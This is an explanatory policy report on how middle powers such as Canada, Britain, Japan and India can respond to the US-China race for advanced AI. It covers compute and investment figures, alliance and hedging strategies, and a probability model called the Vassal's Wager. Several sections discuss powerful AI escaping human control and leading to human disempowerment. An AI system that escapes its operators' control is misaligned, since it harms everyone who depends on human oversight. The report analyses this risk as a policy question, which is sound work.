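# Middle powers and the superpower AI race: sovereignty, deterrence and the risk of domination or attack

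## What a middle power is, and how far it stands behind in AI

A middle power is a state that has influence in world affairs through its economy, technology or armed forces, but cannot set the terms for everyone else. In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), the term has the narrower meaning of a state that can neither lead the development of the most capable AI systems nor, acting alone, stop a superpower from building them. The superpowers are the United States and China, the two states with the resources to compete for the lead. Canada, Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia are all middle powers in this sense. If AI comes to decide which states are strongest, the security of these countries will depend on a contest they cannot win and on how the winner behaves afterwards.

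There is no agreed list of middle powers. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, adds Australia, Britain and Canada but leaves out the Gulf states. *How to survive a predatory world order*, a column in the Hindustan Times, includes ten or fifteen members of the G20 without much argument, along with small countries that control a vital technology and rich ones with ambitions far from home.

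The members have very different assets. Britain has nuclear weapons and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading companies' models for dangerous capabilities. It has no independent frontier developer as large as the American ones, since Google owns the London laboratory DeepMind. The Netherlands has no nuclear weapons, but it has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Making these machines is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut off others' access.

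The United Arab Emirates brings capital and energy. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a venture that plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in data centres in the United States. A Stargate site is also under construction in Abu Dhabi. India's main asset is its 1.4 billion people and the market they form. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure there, and Amazon more than $35 billion by 2030 for AI and logistics. India also has nuclear weapons, and some Indians reject the label "middle power" because they see their country as an emerging great power. A strategy that suits a country with a monopoly on chipmaking machines may be useless to one whose leverage comes from the size of its market.

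### The gap in figures

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and analysis from the research institute, has the newest estimate of who has the computing hardware. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is the standard reference for models and private investment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans that the largest American technology companies gave their investors at the end of October.

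| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI computing capacity has ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18%, all other countries together |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada and France 1 each |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | Britain $5.9bn, France $4.4bn, Canada $4.3bn, India $4.1bn, Germany $3.9bn, Australia $2.5bn, South Korea $1.8bn, Japan $1.1bn |
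| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Fitzgerald) | $720–740bn | – | – |

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the shares in the first row from customs records and domestic production data, so the row shows where chips are located, not who owns or uses them. Epoch also estimated that five American companies (the four in the last row and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Companies can build data centres abroad, so some of the 18% outside the two superpowers is American-owned. On the other hand, many AI supercomputers are open to remote users through cloud services, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper, so a firm in Munich can rent machines in Virginia for as long as the owner and the owner's government allow it.

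China's share is the least certain number in the table. An older series put the United States at about 75% and China at 15% of the performance of the world's large chip clusters in May 2025. That series covered working clusters at one date, while the new one adds up chips since 2022, so the drop from 15% to 10% is not evidence of a Chinese decline. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing capacity, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even on generous assumptions, China is a distant second in hardware. This report treats it as a superpower because of its models, its state funding and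 its capacity to make its own chips.

The model counts also have limits. Epoch's curators choose "notable" models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, and Stanford HAI assigned each to the countries where its authors' institutions are based. The snapshot dates from February 2026. South Korea's science ministry later reported higher figures for the same year, with 59 models for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Both counts rank the three countries in the same order. But a notable model is not necessarily a leading one, and the Korean models are impressive for their cost but do not match the best American and Chinese systems.

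The investment row covers private financing rounds for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It leaves out government money, which matters most for China, where state-backed funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, by one estimate. The omission is smaller for the middle powers. The seven states named at the start of this section together attracted about $23.6 billion in private investment in 2025, a twelfth of the American total.

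Capital spending is separate from the investment figures and should not be added to them. Much of it goes to AI, but it covers everything long-lived that a company buys, including buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and some of it goes to sites outside the United States. For comparison, the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public funding and, it hopes, at least €20 billion from private investors. The four American companies spend that much in about two weeks.

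The computing power needed to keep up also keeps growing. The total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a government bought the same amount every quarter, its share of new computing power would halve in that time.

Middle powers lag in making AI systems and in controlling who can switch them off, but their people still use AI. Stanford HAI estimates that 54% of people in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States.

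### Why a lead might matter so much

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Compute" usually means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run them. The amount of compute available limits how many copies of a system can work at once, so an owner with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies. Anyone can download published, or "open-weight", models that trail the frontier by months rather than years. This narrows the gap in quality but does not relieve the shortage of machines to run the models on.

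Many of the fears and hopes in this debate concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), a form of AI that does not exist yet and would far exceed human ability in nearly all strategically important tasks, from weapons design to cyber operations to persuasion. Segal writes that many leaders of the frontier companies think ASI could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. The route to ASI that worries strategists most is automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. In most technologies, followers can catch up by copying the leader, but this feedback could widen a lead of a few months. Segal concludes that in that scenario the middle powers would never close the gap.

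A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. It is hard to achieve, mainly because of nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state deters attack by threatening to retaliate with destruction that no attacker would accept. The threat is credible only if some of the state's weapons would survive a first strike. Britain seeks this "second-strike capability" by keeping a missile submarine at sea at all times. Survival matters more than the size of the arsenal, since even a few warheads that get through can destroy cities. An AI leader would have to neutralise such forces or get its way without provoking their use.

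The leader might also lose control of its AI systems, meaning that they act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. A middle power may suffer the consequences even though laboratories abroad make the decisions that raise or lower the risk.

A friendly superpower might promise its allies that, in return for their support during the AI race, it will respect their independence and share the benefits. If it wins, it will no longer need their support, and nobody will be strong enough to hold it to its word. This is a commitment problem: allies cannot rely on a promise that the superpower will later have the power, and perhaps the motive, to break. Sincerity does not solve this, because a different government may be in office when the promise falls due.

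### The old choices and Carney's answer

Scholars of international relations usually sort a weaker state's options for dealing with stronger ones into three. It can side with the strong and hope for protection or a share of the spoils (bandwagoning). It can balance, by arming itself or joining others against the strongest power. Or it can hedge, keeping ties with both rivals so that neither can ruin it by turning hostile. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers similar options in its advice on AI: align with one superpower, share sovereignty with other countries to gain influence, or use AI from several countries. Its remaining option, to specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, fits less neatly, because it gives a state something to bargain with whichever side it takes.

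Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave the best-known political statement of this predicament in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that the world was living through a rupture, not a transition. He said that great powers had begun to use tariffs, financial infrastructure and supply chains as weapons, and that the institutions middle powers had relied on were under threat. He borrowed the Czech dissident Václav Havel's image of a greengrocer who puts a party slogan he doesn't believe in his window to avoid trouble. Carney argued that countries that still praised the rules-based order were doing the same, and that compliance would not keep them safe.

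He was nearly as critical of each state looking after only itself. He said a world of fortresses would be poorer and more fragile, and that a state negotiating alone with a hegemon accepts what it is offered, which he called "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He warned that middle powers that were not "at the table" would be "on the menu", so he wanted them to share the cost of resilience and form different coalitions for different issues.

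The speech barely mentions AI. Carney listed it among the fields in which Canada was speeding up investment, and said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not eventually have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). He did not mention superintelligence or loss of control. His remedy is meant for economic coercion, where several medium-sized markets can combine into a large one. It is much less clear whether it would work in a race for superintelligence, because a combined market does not by itself give a coalition a frontier model or the means to stop someone else's.

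The speech won much praise at the time, though not from Donald Trump, as Berry and Shelton (2026) reported the next day in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*. The record since then is patchy. European leaders stood by Denmark when Trump threatened to take Greenland and, with help from alarmed financial markets, saw him settle for a security pact. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, has refused under heavy Chinese pressure to retract her statement that an attack on Taiwan would endanger Japan. But the Hindustan Times column also reports a good deal of private grumbling. Officials in Tokyo point out that only America can deter China, and a senior European remarks that Canada, safe in the far north of the Americas, can risk a defiance that Europe cannot. The column's broader criticism is that Carney warned of rivalry between the great powers when collusion between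 them has lately done more harm. Much of this rests on unnamed diplomats, but Tokyo's point that only America can deter China would be hard to dispute.

The largest AI groupings have formed around the superpowers. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and, since June 2026, the European Union. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan hedged by joining both, which may become harder to do. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that signatories of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. Brookings notes that the wording would apply to a club of middle powers as readily as to a Chinese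 one. ECFR proposed such a club a few weeks after Davos, for joint research and shared computing centres. The proposal postponed rules for AI because most middle powers had so far shown little interest in governing the technology together.

There are four competing views on what middle powers should do. The first is that they have already lost control of their own security and can only back a superpower and hope. The second is that secure access to a superpower's AI is enough. The third is that they must build frontier AI of their own, and the fourth is that they should jointly stop or control the race. These views differ on five questions: whether a lead in AI would give a state power over all others, whether a middle power can deter a superpower, whether the race would lead to war and to attacks on middle powers, who bears the risk if a superpower loses control of its AI, and whether a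 dominant power would respect other states' sovereignty.

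## The view that middle powers' security is out of their own hands

The bleakest of the four views is that a middle power has no good options once the superpowers start racing for superintelligence. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for it in *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a paper on how states would behave if AI advanced quickly and no international agreement restrained it. They conclude that a middle power stays safe only if a superpower wins the race without a devastating war, keeps control of its AI, and then chooses to respect the middle power's sovereignty, none of which the middle power decides. Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, so the paper has a political purpose as well as an academic one.

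### Why the superpowers would race

AI progress now depends on many factors, including researchers, chips, electricity and money. Amadori and colleagues argue that this would change if AI systems took over the steps that limit the pace of AI research. A country's progress in every strategically important field would then depend on how good its best AI was at improving AI, and the country could turn that progress into overwhelming military power. They think this makes a future of fast AI progress easier to forecast than most, because one factor would outweigh all the others.

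This forecast depends on a simple assumption that may not hold, though. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories in war, because opposing armed forces adapt.

The next step in the argument is that the leader's advantage can only grow. Amadori and colleagues suppose that the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. On that assumption, the gap widens until the leader has a decisive strategic advantage. Fast progress alone would not widen the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries' AI systems both improve by 10% a month and that one country is six months ahead. Its AI is about 77% better than its rival's, and it stays 77% better as long as both keep up the same pace. If the leader instead improves by 12% a month and the follower by 10%, the leader's AI is about 2.2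 times as good as the follower's after one year and 2.7 times as good after two.

A follow-up, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which allow a stable standoff between rivals. It argues that AI research may instead be winner-take-all, with no safety for whoever comes second.

A superpower that believed this would consider losing the race unacceptable. Amadori and colleagues therefore expect states to back the race to superintelligence heavily, either through a national project or by funding and guarding private companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar danger using the older idea of the security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

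Donald Trump seemed to confirm the prediction in September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The remark is good evidence that he opposes restraint, but weak evidence of a plan to build ASI. He had already ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, because he thought it sounded better. He was apparently unaware that the word has a specific meaning in the field, according to *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams.

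Amadori and colleagues see three ways for the race to end. One superpower may achieve a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Powerful AI may escape human control, which they consider irreversible at that level of capability, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The third possibility is a major war. Amadori and colleagues think that followers who can see that they are about to lose for good would probably use their last chance to disable the leader's programme by force.

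The forecast of war explicitly depends on followers noticing the leader's progress in time, either because it is predictable or because the leader fails to hide it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives reasons to doubt that rivals would see this progress clearly. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek both surprised the United States. A secret nuclear test was easier to detect than AI progress because aircraft with paper filters could collect the radioactive traces.

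*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, presents an argument that progress would be slow enough for China to notice an American breakthrough in its early stages, and a counterargument that China could follow the research closely and still misjudge where it was leading. A rival that notices nothing will not attack, but it may lose without a fight. For a middle power, secrecy therefore lowers the risk of war but raises the risk that one superpower becomes dominant without warning.

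### What a middle power cannot do alone

Competing is the most obvious response for middle powers, but under the paper's assumptions it is the least promising, because they start so far back that they would only fall further behind.

Some middle powers could instead withhold supplies. Amadori and colleagues mention Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are critical to the supply chain for AI hardware. They accept that these countries could delay a superpower's programme, but expect the superpower to build its own supply chain within a few years. If superintelligence is three to five years away, as many leaders of the frontier companies think, such a delay could last as long as the race. But an embargo would not take away the chips that superpowers already have.

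Britain, France and India could still, in principle, threaten a nuclear strike if a superpower came close to ASI. The authors consider this "exceedingly shaky" deterrence. The red line would be hazy because AI research has no event as clear as tanks crossing a border. Carrying out the threat would also be final. A state can tighten sanctions step by step to show that it is serious, but it cannot wage a nuclear war in stages and wait for a response to each one.

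All three arguments are about countries acting alone. The authors are more hopeful about a coalition, and their follow-up paper proposes an agreement for one.

### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that can neither compete nor deter may bandwagon with one of the superpowers and hope that its patron wins. Amadori and colleagues call this the Vassal's Wager. Four things have to go right for it to pay off:

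- the patron reaches superintelligence first;
- no catastrophic war breaks out on the way;
- the patron keeps control of its AI;
- the patron respects its ally's sovereignty afterwards.

Chatham House explicitly rejects the word "vassal" for the United Arab Emirates. It says Abu Dhabi used its capital, energy and location to win real concessions from Washington in return for alignment. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to take advantage of America's need for help against China. Such bargaining works while the race is still on, but the authors think that once the patron has won, its ally would have no recourse against anything the patron did.

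The chance that all four things go right is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later one, given that those before it have held. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose for illustration that the patron has a 60% chance of holding the lead when the race reaches its final stage. If it does, there is an 80% chance that no catastrophic war follows. If there is no war, the patron has an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI, and if it keeps control, a 70% chance of respecting its ally's sovereignty. The chance that all four go right is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 27%. The wager therefore has about a 73% chance of failing, even though each condition is more likely than not to hold.

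The table changes one probability at a time and leaves the other three as they were.

| Condition | Illustrative starting value | Chance that the wager pays off if this value is 0.1 lower | If it is 0.1 higher | If it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patron wins | 0.6 | 22% | 31% | 45% |
| No catastrophic war | 0.8 | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| The patron keeps control | 0.8 | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| The patron respects sovereignty | 0.7 | 23% | 31% | 38% |

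An ally's choice of patron mainly affects the top and bottom rows, because it determines which superpower has to win and whose promise the ally must rely on. The choice has much less influence over war and loss of control. A nuclear war or an AI system that nobody could stop might also harm countries that had backed the other side, or neither. In the example, the chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Even if its patron were certain to win and keep its promise, the ally would face a 36% chance of catastrophe.

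The 27% is the chance that the wager succeeds as intended. The ally's chance of staying sovereign is slightly higher, because the rival might win and still respect its sovereignty. Suppose the rival has the other 40% chance of holding the lead, faces the same risks of war and loss of control, and has a 0.2 probability of respecting the sovereignty of its opponent's allies. This adds 0.4 × 0.64 × 0.2, or about 5 percentage points, for a total of 32%.

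A neutral country would do exactly as well as one that chose a side if the winner, whichever side it was, had a 50% chance of respecting the neutral country's sovereignty. So the case for choosing a side depends on how much better a dominant superpower would treat its allies than neutral countries, which is very hard to judge in advance.

The conditions can also conflict with each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players act as governments in an AI race. The facilitators found that players in the role of China tended to prioritize AI that does what its developers intend, so the risk from AI itself was often low in games that China won. But they also often saw careful safety work undone at the end, when states that were behind started a conflict to stop an adversary from locking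 in its dominance.

If the real world resembled the game, a patron that was good at keeping control could still end up in a war before it finished the race. Real leaders may be much more reluctant than players to start a war, but even these impressions from a game are a reason not to treat the four probabilities as independent.

### If AI progress levels off

AI progress might instead level off before AI systems can automate AI research, decide a war between superpowers or escape human control. Amadori and colleagues treat this case in less detail because no single factor would decide the outcome, which makes it harder to predict. They still see three dangers for middle powers.

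The first danger is new weapons, including some that might break mutual assured destruction. The threat to mutual assured destruction may be smaller than it sounds. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two researchers, argues that a 95% effective first strike would still leave 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, which is enough to deter most leaders. But the first danger also includes weapons that leave nuclear deterrence intact, and a country without nuclear weapons could have much to fear from those.

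Automation by foreign companies is the danger most specific to middle powers. The leading AI companies are based in the superpowers. On this view, if they automate large parts of the German or Canadian economy, Germany or Canada will lose much of its diplomatic leverage. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* explains how this could happen. When AI replaces workers in the United States, the American government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. In a middle power, the income that used to go to local workers flows to American AI companies, and the government there can do little about it.

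Leicht adds that a growth gap of 3% a year is material for jokes about poor Europeans, but a gap of 10% or more would be existential. If two economies start out equal, a gap of 3 percentage points leaves one about a third larger after ten years, and a gap of 10 points leaves it about two and a half times as large. The weaker country may then have nothing left to bargain with. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, gives the example of a dominant power that wants a country's land, a military base or a resource, and would not need superintelligence to get it.

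The paper also warns that persuasive AI could produce manipulative media on a massive scale, with each message aimed at a narrow group. Democracies are more exposed because they depend on open public debate. Canada, Japan, Germany and most of the other middle powers discussed here are democracies, so they face this danger as well as the economic one.

This case leaves a government much more to do, including defending against misuse, retraining workers, deciding which foreign services to depend on and bargaining over the terms. Leicht agrees with Amadori and colleagues that middle powers have little influence over how the superpowers develop AI, but he concludes that middle powers should focus on this kind of work. His advice is sound if AI levels off or advances slowly. If a superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage within a few years, even excellent retraining and cyber defence would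 not protect a country's sovereignty.

### What the model takes for granted

The argument treats each superpower as a single rational actor that knows it wants to win. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* notes that neither superpower has clearly said what winning would mean, largely because people within each disagree about it. The disagreement in Washington is now public. The day after Trump's speech at the United Nations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban the creation of superintelligence. Vice-President J.D. Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Such divisions could slow a race down and could also make a superpower's promises to its allies less reliable.

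Every additional serious contender in the race makes it harder to pick the winner. The worked example here assumes only two, the United States and China, but the paper's argument does not require exactly two, since it refers to "laggards" in the plural. With three equally strong contenders and the other illustrative figures unchanged, the chance that the wager succeeds falls from 27% to about 15%.

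The model also depends on an explicit assumption, not presented as proven, that superintelligence would give its owner dominance. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks it more than 50% likely that a country that developed ASI on its own would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the chance is 60%, again for illustration, and the ally keeps its sovereignty whenever its patron fails to achieve dominance, the last term of the wager rises from 0.7 to 0.82, and the overall probability from 27% to 31%. War and loss of control still account for much of the danger.

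The most important premise, which is explicit, is that the superpowers strike no bargain to prevent dangerous AI development. Others dispute this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. The first three conditions of the wager also apply to a superpower. With an even chance of winning and the same illustrative risks as before, its chance of winning peacefully with its AI under control is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%. A rational government might well prefer that both sides halt, provided it could check that the other side had stopped.

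Amadori and colleagues think such a bargain is possible, and ControlAI is working for one. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti (2026) wrote that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices by March. It also drafted a British bill to ban superintelligent AI, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that bills like this one, which lack government backing, usually have little chance of becoming law. The model is therefore best read as a warning about what would happen if this campaign and others like it failed. Amadori and colleagues have a stake in a future without an agreement looking as bad as possible, though that does not make their reasoning wrong.

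A more modest bargain would let the race continue but limit what the winner could do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might accept because it would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

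A middle power could ask for the same protection while both superpowers still fear losing. Delaney objects that such agreements hold only if breaking them has serious consequences. Today other countries can punish a violator by cutting back trade and military cooperation, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to care.

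## The view that secure access to a superpower's AI is enough

Supporters of the second view of what middle powers should do think a country can prosper and defend itself with AI built abroad, provided it can count on access to it. The view concerns the period when AI is already powerful but no state dominates the others. A superpower has most reason to keep its promises during that period, because it still needs its allies.

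### The case for using AI instead of building it

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Ball has advised the White House on AI. In the executive summary, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they also call AI the greatest transformation since the industrial revolution and expect it to upend every country's economic strategy.

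RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence institute, goes further and argues that using AI at scale often matters at least as much as having a slightly more powerful model. A shipyard, a farm or a hospital can get most of the benefit from a model that is nearly as powerful as the best, if it builds the model properly into its daily work, though some military systems may need to be milliseconds faster than an adversary's. Britain and Canada could therefore do well without trying to build the most powerful AI themselves.

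The two arguments depend on different kinds of access. Leicht and Ball want middle powers to use frontier AI, which a few companies control. RUSI's version requires only models that are nearly as good, and many of those are open-weight. ORF Middle East, a research institute, judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks and cost a fraction as much as American proprietary models. A country that has downloaded such a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it has no guarantee that the developer will publish the next one.

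Having a "nearly as good" model is a much weaker position in cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* gives the example of an attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender with version 4. If version 5 finds just one vulnerability that version 4 missed, the attacker gets in. The same may be true on the battlefield as armed forces build AI into their weapons. Leicht's May 2026 essay *Cut Off* criticised middle powers for planning around good-enough models just as economic and security constraints were about to make the best ones scarce. RUSI's argument is convincing for shipyards and clinics, but the computer networks they depend on may need frontier AI to defend them.

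### Who keeps the gains

A country that only buys AI might still end up poor if the sellers kept all the profit. Forethought gives two reasons to hope they would not. First, AI produces little of value without "complements" such as factories, physical labour, experts' know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands, and the owners of these complements may keep most of the gains. The companies behind earlier general-purpose technologies often captured only a small share. Second, most of the world's complements are outside the United States.

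Suppose the owners of complements keep 70% of the gains from AI and 60% of the complements are outside the United States. People and firms elsewhere then receive 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the gains. If AI companies take 70% instead, leaving the owners of complements 30%, the share going abroad falls to 18%.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends largely on how much AI companies compete. Suppose a Canadian insurer lays off the staff of a department that costs $10 million a year and uses American AI instead. If only one company sells AI that can do the work, it can charge nearly $10 million, and most of the money leaves Canada. This is the loss of tax revenue that Leicht worries about. If several companies compete and the price falls to $2 million, the other $8 million stays with the insurer and its customers, and Canada can tax part of it.

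Some of the complements may also lose their value. AI that can do an expert's work makes the expert's know-how less scarce, and good robots would make physical labour less scarce too. Forethought therefore advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries, solar panels and semiconductors. Leicht suggests something similar when he asks what will stay scarce once intelligence is abundant. But Reed, introducing their interview, points out that the United States would still have more leverage, and an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut out foreign suppliers. In the example, if American reindustrialisation reduced the foreign share of complements from 60% to 40%, the share of the gains going abroad would fall from 42% to 28%.

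The economic argument is plausible for the next stage of AI, but much weaker for a world with superintelligence, where the leader might be able to make nearly all the complements itself.

### Siding with one superpower: the Emirati bargain

A state can try to secure access by aligning with one superpower. Chatham House describes alignment as committing fully to one side's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. Its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) argues that the next big advance in AI's cyber capability will probably come from the United States or China. A country that wants protection from such models may need close ties to whoever makes them.

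Chatham House's main example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate. The Emirates offered capital, energy and a useful location, and gave up on full technological independence. In return they got a large data centre, a place in the American data-centre network and privileged access to advanced models. The United States got investment and a partner that depends on American technology, which reinforces its lead.

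Few middle powers could copy this bargain. Britain and Japan have neither the Emirates' cheap energy nor their freedom to spend quickly. Even countries that can afford alignment may have to adopt the superpower's standards and regulations, and they lose access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. They also have few options if the superpower's priorities change. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access over the long term.

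### Bargaining for access

Forethought's plan for middle powers has a first stage that turns this bet into a negotiation. It starts from the premise that nobody knows whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, so the United States needs its allies' help. They should demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought suggests five ways to get them:

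- **Host data centres.** A middle power builds secure sites for an AI company in return for guaranteed access. The company also gains some independence from its own government.
- **Become a large customer.** The more a country uses frontier AI, the more revenue a company loses by cutting it off.
- **Invest.** Once the leading AI companies sell shares to the public, governments could buy large stakes in return for access guarantees.
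- **Support American aims.** If allies give the United States diplomatic and military help, it has a reason to keep them strong.
- **Keep China as an alternative.** Middle powers that make chips or chipmaking machines could threaten to sell them to China instead.

The first of these, hosting data centres, is the most practical. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. He thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be in a good position to ask an AI company for access on equal terms. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so this would be hard to offer. Hosting also carries a military risk, because a data centre that matters to one superpower may be a target for the other.

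The first three methods give AI companies a reason to keep selling abroad. They do much less to influence the American government, which may block sales the companies want to make. The last two target the government, but they are hard to combine, because a country that has proved its loyalty to Washington will struggle to convince anyone that it might turn to Beijing. Japan and South Korea, for example, have important positions in the chip supply chain, but they also rely on American forces for protection. Forethought accepts that threatening to turn to Beijing is far outside what politicians would consider today.

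### Hedging between the superpowers

Other states try to keep both superpowers interested. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with enough technical capacity to matter and enough freedom to avoid a permanent choice. She compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and finds three strategies. The first, delay and hedging, is to put off commitments until it is clearer which technologies and rules will win. The second, selective alignment, is to side with one superpower on some issues but not others. The third, which Tran calls normative intermediation, is to help rival systems of rules work together.

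The last strategy depends on AI being hard to understand. Even a model's developers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Tran cites an image classifier that mistook huskies for wolves in snowy pictures because it had learned to look for snow instead of the animal. Regulators faced a similar problem with medicines. They required clinical trials and monitored drugs after approval, without waiting to understand exactly how each one worked. Tran argues that AI will need similar audits and certificates. The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's AI, so a technically competent country that both trust could do some of the checking and gain influence over the rules.

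This gives a swing state a useful role, but it may not give it a frontier model. Japan, Chatham House's example of hedging, pays for Japanese-language models for government use but still gets its chips from Nvidia and its frontier models from American companies. Hedging also requires expertise to make different suppliers' systems work together, and it may make all of the suppliers' governments suspicious. Chatham House recommends it only to countries with deep technical skills and no immediate threat to their existence. It places Japan in this group, although Japan's neighbours make it doubtful that the country meets the second condition.

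How well these strategies work depends on what the superpowers want from AI. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, a July 2025 essay by Leicht, sketched three possibilities. If the superpowers treat AI like oil, they will want to sell as much as possible, and a middle power needs only enough income to buy it. If they treat AI like a weapon, they will restrict it to a trusted circle, and a middle power must choose a patron and prove that it can keep secrets. In the third case, the United States restricts its models while China gives away slightly weaker ones, so middle powers have to choose between expensive access to the frontier and a cheap alternative that may not be good enough. Less than a year later, the United States gave middle powers a reason to take the last two possibilities seriously.

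### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The EU's institutions and many governments outside the United States struggled to get access, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage.

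Access then widened for a few days. On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to Europe, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO (Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026). According to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to Mythos Preview.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was open to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's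 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

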